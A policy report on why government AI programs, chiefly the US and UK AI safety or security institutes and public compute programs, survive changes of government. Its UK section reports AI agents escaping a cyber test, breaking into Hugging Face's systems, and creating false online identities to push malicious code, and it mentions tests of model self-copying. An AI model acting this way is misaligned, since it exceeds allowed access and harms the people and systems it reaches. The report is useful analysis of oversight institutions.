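The programs that lasted also had a permanent body that could propose the new purpose and include it in the next budget. NASA did this for the space station, the Pentagon for missile defence and the European Commission for ESPRIT. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave jobs to unemployed young men during the Depression, had only temporary administration and funding. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that this left it without a political base when the Second World War removed the need for the program. But a permanent body may choose not to save a program, as when MITI let the Fifth Generation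 project close and started a different one.

### Few cases and many causes

Nine programs are too few to isolate one cause. If each of the seven conditions in the table were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and nine programs can cover at most nine. The conditions also tend to occur together. Compared with the collider, the space station had more widely spread jobs, foreign partners, a new purpose and stronger White House support, so nobody can say how much each contributed to a one-vote margin. Even Alvey and ESPRIT, the most similar pair, answered to different governments.

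Historians and political scientists wrote about these programs because they were large or ended dramatically. Programs that lapsed or continued quietly have been studied less and might show a different pattern.

Larger samples have not produced a simple answer either. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) returned to the 142 independent agencies and noted that earlier research had found no single factor, or set of factors, that explains why some last longer. It found that the number of agencies competing for federal money and political attention also affected survival. Its theory predicts that more agencies will close when many are competing, but not which ones.

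## What happened to the US AI safety institute after its founders left office?

The founders of the US AI Safety Institute left office less than fifteen months after they created it. Donald Trump's administration kept the institute, gave it different tasks and renamed it twice. In December 2026 it still had staff and money, but it had gone through three heads since April and had stopped publishing its findings.

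### A new institute in an old standards agency

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, during the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department, among other things, to write guidelines for testing advanced models. His commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in her department. NIST does not regulate companies, so they could show it their models without giving a regulator access.

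Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company and published the results.

No law required the institute to exist, and Biden's order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up, and a March 2024 spending law allowed it up to $10 million. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, sponsored a bill with Republican colleagues to establish the institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that summer, but it went no further.

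### The order goes and the institute stays

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The institute stayed open because it did not depend on the order, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. In February, Kelly left, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

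On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the renaming alongside a Senate proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee had just made compliance a condition of certain federal broadband funding. An administration this opposed to AI regulation could have closed the institute, but Lutnick gave it a new mandate.

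He directed the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would continue making voluntary agreements with developers, and would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. The earlier mandate was broader in that it covered risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security.

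Both mandates included testing models for dangerous abilities, so the center's specialists could continue much of their earlier work. Competition with China was now a larger part of the reason for it. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, weaker than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack.

### Three heads in four months

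The Trump administration began to take AI risk more seriously in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. The shift revived the rationale for the center, which Trump had earlier set aside.

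According to ABC News, the administration hired a director for the center in April and fired that person within days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, then took the job and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official called the appointment interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head while still running NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

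The center also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Unlike the contractors behind missile defence, OpenAI receives no money from the program it defends. A company in its position may value government testing because it reassures customers, or because the alternative could be a more powerful regulator.

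Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new wording by 30 September 2026. By 12 October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to be a change of vocabulary. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center is still a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

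### Less independence or more influence?

Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

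Critics consider this a loss of independence and fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, in deference to the technology industry. The worry is reasonable because the administration relies on the companies' cooperation, and a published test showing that a leading model was dangerous would embarrass both the company and the administration. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

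Others argue, also plausibly, that officials who work close to the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office inside NIST is far from the people who make decisions about AI. The center has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before deployment, and its results are more useful if somebody with authority reads them.

The events of October suggest that AI risk gained prominence in the White House faster than the center did. On 4 October, Trump announced an AI "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to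 set up a system for reporting incidents. The White House told the Associated Press that the president's council of science advisers would produce the risk report. The center's staff might contribute to both jobs, but the administration put other people in charge of them. Losing three senior officials would also weaken a small organisation, however much influence the three gained.

### The battery additive affair

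NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, also had a dispute with a new administration over a test result. In the early 1950s the bureau tested AD-X2, a powder that a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. The tests found no useful effect. Ritchie complained to members of Congress and won the sympathy of Dwight Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, who thought the bureau gave too little weight to satisfied customers. In March 1953 Weeks's department forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign.

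Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the bureau's employees reportedly considered leaving. In April Weeks let Astin stay on temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences examined the tests, and in August he made the reinstatement permanent. The academy's committee supported the bureau that autumn.

Congress had established the bureau by statute in 1901, but Weeks could still remove Astin as its director. Weeks backed down because other scientists could judge the dispute for themselves. The bureau had described its method, the product was on sale, and any competent laboratory could treat one set of batteries with the powder, leave another set untreated and compare them.

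Outsiders would find it much harder to defend the center in the same way, because it often tests models that the public cannot yet use and no longer publishes its reports. ABC News gave no reason for the dismissal in April 2026 and did not connect it to a test. If a future director were dismissed over a test result, scientists might not know which result to check.

The bureau's recovery was also incomplete. Later in 1953 the government moved the bureau's weapons laboratories and a large part of its staff to the Defense Department. An outside committee had recommended the transfer, so it was not obviously a punishment. The bureau kept its director and its independence in testing but lost much of its budget.

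### Ten million dollars and a bill to double it

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The limit was the same in 2024, so inflation has reduced what the money buys. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, gives a higher figure of $15 million. ABC News puts the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

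On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total.

Obernolte thought his bill's funding was too low for the tasks it assigned. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill later. This resembles the bargains Scheffler described, except that the sponsors only postponed the choice, since Obernolte expected to have a better figure by the time the House voted.

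The House had not held that vote by 17 September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the floor. If this Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing the bill, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Babin will no longer be chairman. The bill has a good chance of returning because it won every vote in committee, but new leaders will decide when.

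The center's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, also seems unsettled. SpacePolicyOnline reported that on 23 November the White House asked for NASA money in the next continuing resolution. Congress funds NASA and the Commerce Department in the same annual bill, so it had evidently not yet passed that bill. A continuing resolution normally keeps spending at the previous year's rate, so the center is probably still running on about $10 million a year.

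Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also included the center in a much larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, released in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists formally establishing the center near the top. The draft would authorize $100 million a year and let the center pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

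In return, the Great American AI Act would have replaced the main state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Bullock judged it the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Few people objected to establishing the center in law, but the bill's sponsors put that provision in the larger draft, so its passage depended on a dispute over the powers of the states.

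Codification might also do little for the center's independence. The draft took its text on the center from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. That text would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The secretary could then presumably replace a director as quickly as the administration did in April. Congress could also defund the center without repealing its statute, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

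### What has lasted so far

The organisation has existed continuously and stayed in the Commerce Department through both renamings, so Lewis would count it as a survivor. It would come closer to his definition of a terminated agency if the rest of the staff followed the three officials to the White House.

The center's budget hardly changed when its founders left office or when the administration began to worry about AI-driven cyber attacks. Apollo's budget, by contrast, began to fall while the program still had its political rationale. The center's budget is only $10 million a year, so cutting it would save little.

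The mandate changed most clearly when a new president took office. National security and competition with China replaced the broader idea of safety, although the center still had no power to compel companies.

The center's work is the hardest part to judge. The center kept testing under its new mandate and published results in 2025, and Reuters's description implies that it still tests models before deployment. The White House's September request to hold models back from the British institute also implied that US agencies were conducting their own reviews. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these reviews the center carried out or how thorough they were. Confidential tests can still protect the public if officials act on the results, but the officials in this case have promised mainly voluntary measures.

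### Three bills that would create a regulator

Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government real power over AI developers, and the center's place differs in each plan. Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft she wrote with Obernolte. Under the July 2026 version, an under secretary would license private organisations to verify developers' safety work and would receive reports of serious incidents (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Trahan's November revision added the risk that AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control and set a federal minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

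Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

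The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last column, which gives the likely consequence for the center.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release | Consequence for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | Government could block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | It could become technical staff to the new regulator, or lose its role to the verifiers |
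| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Developers would need approval before release | It could check the verifiers' work, if the regulator kept it |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block them | It would become a regulator |

The main disagreement is whether private firms or the government should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that AI moves faster than any law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours government testing for now. It argues that there are only about five leading developers, and that the government could test them itself, perhaps faster and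 more independently than a private industry that does not yet exist.

The Institute for Security and Technology adds that mandatory testing by the center would be only as strong as the center's capacity. The center's current $10 million comes to about $2 million a year for each of those five developers, to cover every release. The $100 million that Obernolte wanted would provide $20 million for each. If the testing requirement took effect before the money arrived, the center could either delay new models while it caught up or approve them after a superficial review.

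The SAFE AI Act would change the center most. It would let the center require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within stated bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would allow the center to forbid fully automated AI research. The center would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill, but it would gain opponents. OpenAI supports a voluntary testing office but might not support a body able to slow its research.

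Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may influence the choice. She is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over in January. In October she published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Any of the three proposals would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

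Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before Americans elect Trump's successor.

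## Why has the British institute grown through changes of prime minister, and how have other countries' institutes fared?

Britain's AI Security Institute has no firmer legal basis than its American counterpart, but its budget is about eight times as large, it still publishes research, and three prime ministers from two parties have kept it. Its growth is recent. Until October 2026, the government planned to give it slightly less each year than it had received in 2025.

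### A taskforce made permanent

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. That November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. DSIT kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and building British AI capability, which left the institute with testing and safety research.

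The government also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The promise did not bind later governments, but it created an expectation of funding well past the next election.

In the months after October 2023, the institute hired 23 researchers, recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. When Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the July 2024 election, it inherited an institute that was already operating.

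### What the new name altered

Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He also added a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse.

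The founding paper of 2023 had listed four areas for testing, and most of them survived the change.

| Area in the 2023 plan | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons, cyber attacks and other misuse | Kept and enlarged, with crime added |
| Effects on society, including bias and harm to democracy | Bias dropped, some work on persuasion continued |
| Strength of a model's safeguards | Kept |
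| Loss of human control | Kept |

Loss of control is the best test of whether "security" had displaced "safety", because a model could cause it without a hostile user. Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. A December 2025 report by the AI Security Institute included tests of whether models could copy themselves from one computer to another without help. The institute also published a study that year finding that chatbots can change people's political opinions, a subject close to the social questions Kyle had seemed to set aside.

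Some critics objected to the military connection. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. The partnership was less of a change than the statement suggests, since the 2023 paper had already promised to draw on defence and intelligence experts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the British and American renamings as part of a general move from safety towards security.

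Secrecy is a better-founded worry. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It still publishes far more than the American center. In October 2026, for instance, it released a study of whether developers can make biological models safer by filtering their training data.

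### A flat budget, then £120 million

The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the money came from the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Starmer's program for spreading the use of AI. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly figures.

| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 60 |
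| 2027/28 | 60 |
| 2028/29 | 60 |
| 2029/30 | 60 |

The money amounted to a small cut, although DSIT described it as enough "to maintain current operations". The institute would lose 9 percent in the first year and then get no increase for inflation, while the department's research budget grew faster than prices. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

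On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million, equal to half the existing four-year total. It did not say when the money would be spent. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

### Closer to the prime minister

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and within days broke up DSIT, the department Sunak had created three years earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where the department's parts went. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, alongside a new taskforce on AI strategy.

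Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found that AI policy was the most fragmented area after the reorganisation, split among three parts of government. He could not tell how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee from day to day, although Burnham had promoted him to attend Cabinet. A consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before the autumn.

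The institute fared better in Burnham's reorganisation than its neighbours did. Ball compares it with the Government Digital Service, which had early success in putting public services online because the Cabinet Office backed it when other departments resisted. Burnham moved that service to the culture ministry, which has little political weight, and moved the institute into the centre of government. Lewis would count the institute as a survivor because it moved whole. On 30 November, its website still placed it inside the abolished department.

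The institute's leadership has been less stable than its budget. Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025 and was still interim director in May 2026. By November 2026 two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, ran the institute. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

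### Why it survived and why it grew

Several things helped the institute survive, most of them in place by early 2025. Its budget was set for years at a time, so Burnham's ministers did not have to find money for it when they took over. It also had technical staff that no ordinary department could assemble quickly.

The institute also had users inside the government. The Home Office worked with its criminal misuse team, the defence laboratory worked with it on the scientific abilities of models that have both civilian and military uses, and it drew on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. These bodies would lose a service if the institute closed. Patashnik's argument about investments that depend on a policy probably applies better to them than to the AI companies, which could carry on without it.

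The companies still gave the institute essential access to their models. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that it had received the latest main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. All three are also supporting a related project, a new AI Biosecurity Lab that the Treasury announced together with the institute's extra money. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Google DeepMind will be a partner.

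Each prime minister could also justify the institute by his own aims. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety. Kyle told the committee that the country could not seize AI's opportunities without reducing its risks, which made the institute part of Starmer's plan for economic growth. Burnham presents it as protection for the public. NASA and the missile-defence organisation had to change much of their work to suit a new rationale, but the institute could keep testing models under all three prime ministers.

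The staff, agency partnerships and access do not explain the £120 million, because they already existed in October 2025, when DSIT planned a flat budget. The level of alarm, however, changed over the following year.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cyber test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the institute then found similar behaviour in its own tests. In 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false identities online and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched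 off some of the developers' protections to test the limits of what the models could do, so ordinary customers would be less likely to see this behaviour.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links these incidents to the October funding, and the timing supports that link. The institute therefore helped produce the evidence that led to its own funding increase. A body whose job is to find danger has some interest in finding it, as the history of missile-defence forecasts suggests. But OpenAI and Meta reported incidents of their own that summer, against their commercial interest, so the institute was not the only source of the alarm.

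The institute's 29 November letter to Burnham came too late to affect the Budget. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's directors wrote that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but said they were highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

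The letter raised the institute's standing. Burnham published it, quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He told the members it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since July. A cyber attack, apparently aided by AI, had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before.

### It still has to ask

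The institute has no statute of its own. Sunak's government created it with a policy paper, and Burnham moved it with an announcement. It has no power to make a company hand over a model. Its original access came from promises companies had made to the taskforce, and in 2023 the government could say only that it would seek the same for the institute. Its researchers also do not learn how companies train their leading models, The Star reports, so they must mostly judge a system from its behaviour.

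In September 2026 the White House interrupted the institute's access to new American models for 17 days, which showed how weak the institute's position was. More money would not have restored access any sooner. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation, after working with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

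In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, had called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), its report found that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical skill, but that this body's findings did not lead to regulatory action. A separate regulator would let the AI Security Institute keep its cooperative relations with companies, though the companies might become more guarded if they expected its findings to reach the regulator.

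Ministers have moved towards legislation but continue to rely on voluntary cooperation. In July Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation. In October he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and it proposed the clause on inspecting AI companies. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing.

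### Institutes in other countries

Most other governments also founded their institutes by executive decision. Only the European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position, because it enforces part of a statute.

| Body | Start | Legal footing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Government decision | Part of a state agency for information technology |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Government decision | An existing university centre with a new task |
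| Canada | November 2024 | Government decision | Run by the industry department, with outside research partners |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Government decision, then a statute | Part of a state electronics research institute |
| India | January 2025 | Government decision | A network of universities and other partners |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission decision, then the AI Act | Part of the Commission |

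Other countries' institutes are mostly small. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than the American center receives. Singapore made its existing Digital Trust Centre its national institute. It had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million to study privacy and other ways of making data and software trustworthy. This change of mission was unusually safe because the government that funded the centre also chose its new task.

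South Korea's institute has faced the most severe political upheaval. It opened in November 2024 under President Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law six days later and lost office the following April. Parliament passed the country's AI Basic Act during the crisis, and the opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June 2025. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, so it offers weaker protection than it may appear to.

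The EU AI Office has the powers that the British institute lacks. The Commission, the EU's executive, set it up by its own decision. The AI Act then made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and required it to give that work to the office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

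The EU's AI Act lets the Commission reorganise the AI Office, but the duty to supervise models would remain until the European Parliament and the member governments amended the law. The mandate is therefore more secure than the office itself. The British institute has strong support, but its mandate depends on ministers rather than legislation.

### The network drops "safety"

In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India set up its institute later and was still not listed as a member a year after the network formed. The network's *Mission Statement* committed members to common approaches to safety research, testing and guidance.

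In December 2025, the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Japanese, South Korean, Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names, so the change seems to have followed British and American preferences. The neutral, technical title probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

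The network's work changed less, because testing methods had been among its original aims. It has since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluating models, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to reach a wider agreement on AI safety, called the "Manchester Compact". He has asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. The G20 includes India and China, neither of which was in the network when it changed its name.

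## How secure are government compute programs?

A testing institute needs a similar amount of money every year, whereas a public compute program needs hundreds of millions of pounds or dollars at the start and again for each new machine. The compute program is therefore most at risk before the government signs the contract for a machine, and again when that machine needs replacing.

A compute program also gains more defenders than a testing institute does. Suppliers want the order, the host region wants the building and jobs, and researchers want computing time. These interests weaken when a machine needs replacing. The supplier has already been paid, and most researchers do not mind where the next machine stands, so only the host region has a strong reason to want it in the same place.

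Strategic Computing and Alvey paid for research into better computers, and others could build on the results for years. Government compute programs mostly buy commercial chips, which newer chips soon outperform.

### How fast a public machine loses ground

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

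Suppose a government buys a machine equal to 1 percent of all the AI computing power sold in one quarter. If quarterly sales double every nine months, the machine's share of a new quarter's sales after *t* months is

*s(t) = 1% × 2^(−t/9)*.

Four years is 48 months, or about 5.3 doublings, so quarterly sales will be about 40 times as large. The machine will then equal 1 percent ÷ 40, or about 0.025 percent, of a quarter's sales. Most of the loss comes early, with the share falling to 0.4 percent after one year and 0.16 percent after two.

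The machine is as fast as on the day it opened, so a chemist's simulation that took a week in the first year still takes a week in the fourth. Its relative decline matters to researchers who want to train or study models close to the size that companies are building, because that size keeps growing. Sales growth may also slow. If sales doubled only every eighteen months, the machine would still equal about 0.16 percent of a quarter's sales after four years.

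The political rationale affects how much a program costs to continue. A government that promises its scientists a good national supercomputer can replace it every six to eight years at a similar price. If it promises to keep them near the frontier of AI, it has to buy far more computing power each time, and later ministers who did not make that promise have to accept the larger bill.

### Five programs and their reasons

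Governments usually justify public computing by citing scientific research, rivalry with China, independence from foreign suppliers or economic growth. The table shows how much those reasons changed in five programs.

| Program | Main reasons at the start | Change of governing party since | Later reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Science | Conservative to Labour, 2024 | Science and growth |
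| US National AI Research Resource | University access, trustworthy AI | Democratic to Republican, 2025 | University access, American leadership |
| Genesis Mission | Faster science, American dominance in AI | None | The same, with quantum computing added |
| EU AI gigafactories | Independence, growth | None | The same |
| IndiaAI Mission | Access for start-ups and researchers, Indian-made models | None | The same |

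New governments changed the wording of compute programs more than their substance. Britain's case is the most useful for judging how secure these programs are, because ministers cancelled a machine without disputing its rationale.

### Edinburgh loses a supercomputer and gets it back

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced an £800 million exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh that would perform a billion billion calculations a second. The university said it would be 50 times faster than any existing British machine, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025).

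Labour won the general election of July 2024 and within weeks dropped the Edinburgh project, along with a £500 million fund for AI supercomputers. Times Higher Education reported that the government presented this as one of many difficult spending decisions, after the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said she had found a £22 billion hole in the public finances. Officials added that the Conservatives had promised the Edinburgh money but never formally allocated it. Conservatives repeatedly disputed this. *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (Landi, 2024) quotes one reply, that both projects had benefited from a research budget that had risen to a record £20 billion a year.

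Whoever was right, ministers had announced the computer before anyone had signed a contract to buy it. The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house it, but that did not save the project. Texas also lost the Super Collider after putting its own money into it.

In June 2025, ten months after the cancellation, the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh (Computer Weekly, *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge*, 2025). There had been no election in between, and the scientific case was the same. But in October 2024 Reeves had loosened her borrowing rules to allow more capital investment, which probably made room for the project.

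The second promise was more cautious than the first. DSIT (2025) said it would work with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, to ensure that the system's size was value for money. The delay also set the program back. At You's rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power more than doubled in those ten months, while the budget fell by £50 million.

Edinburgh's longer history is more reassuring. The university has housed Britain's national supercomputers since HECToR opened in 2007, and governments led by both main parties have paid for them. ARCHER replaced HECToR in 2013, and ARCHER2 followed in 2021. The scientific users and specialist staff stayed through each replacement. Labour's cancellation interrupted that pattern for less than a year.

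DSIT has promised to expand the AI Research Resource, Britain's separate program for AI research, which includes the Isambard-AI machine, at least 20-fold by 2030. If world sales of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, they will grow about 64-fold in the four and a half years to 2030. At that rate, a 20-fold expansion would leave British researchers with a smaller share of the world's computing power than they started with.

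Reeves's 2025 spending review also allocated up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit, meant to support British AI companies. In Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*, the lawyer Sarah Cameron argued that publicly controlled computing should guarantee access "at times of disruption". Independence was now a reason to spend, alongside science and growth, although Britain would still buy most of its chips from American companies.

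### The US research resource gets staff before chips

The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models. Congress ordered a study of the idea in a law passed at the end of Donald Trump's first term. In January 2023 the resulting task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

Congress did not provide that money. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to start a pilot instead. The pilot opened in January 2024 with resources donated by companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

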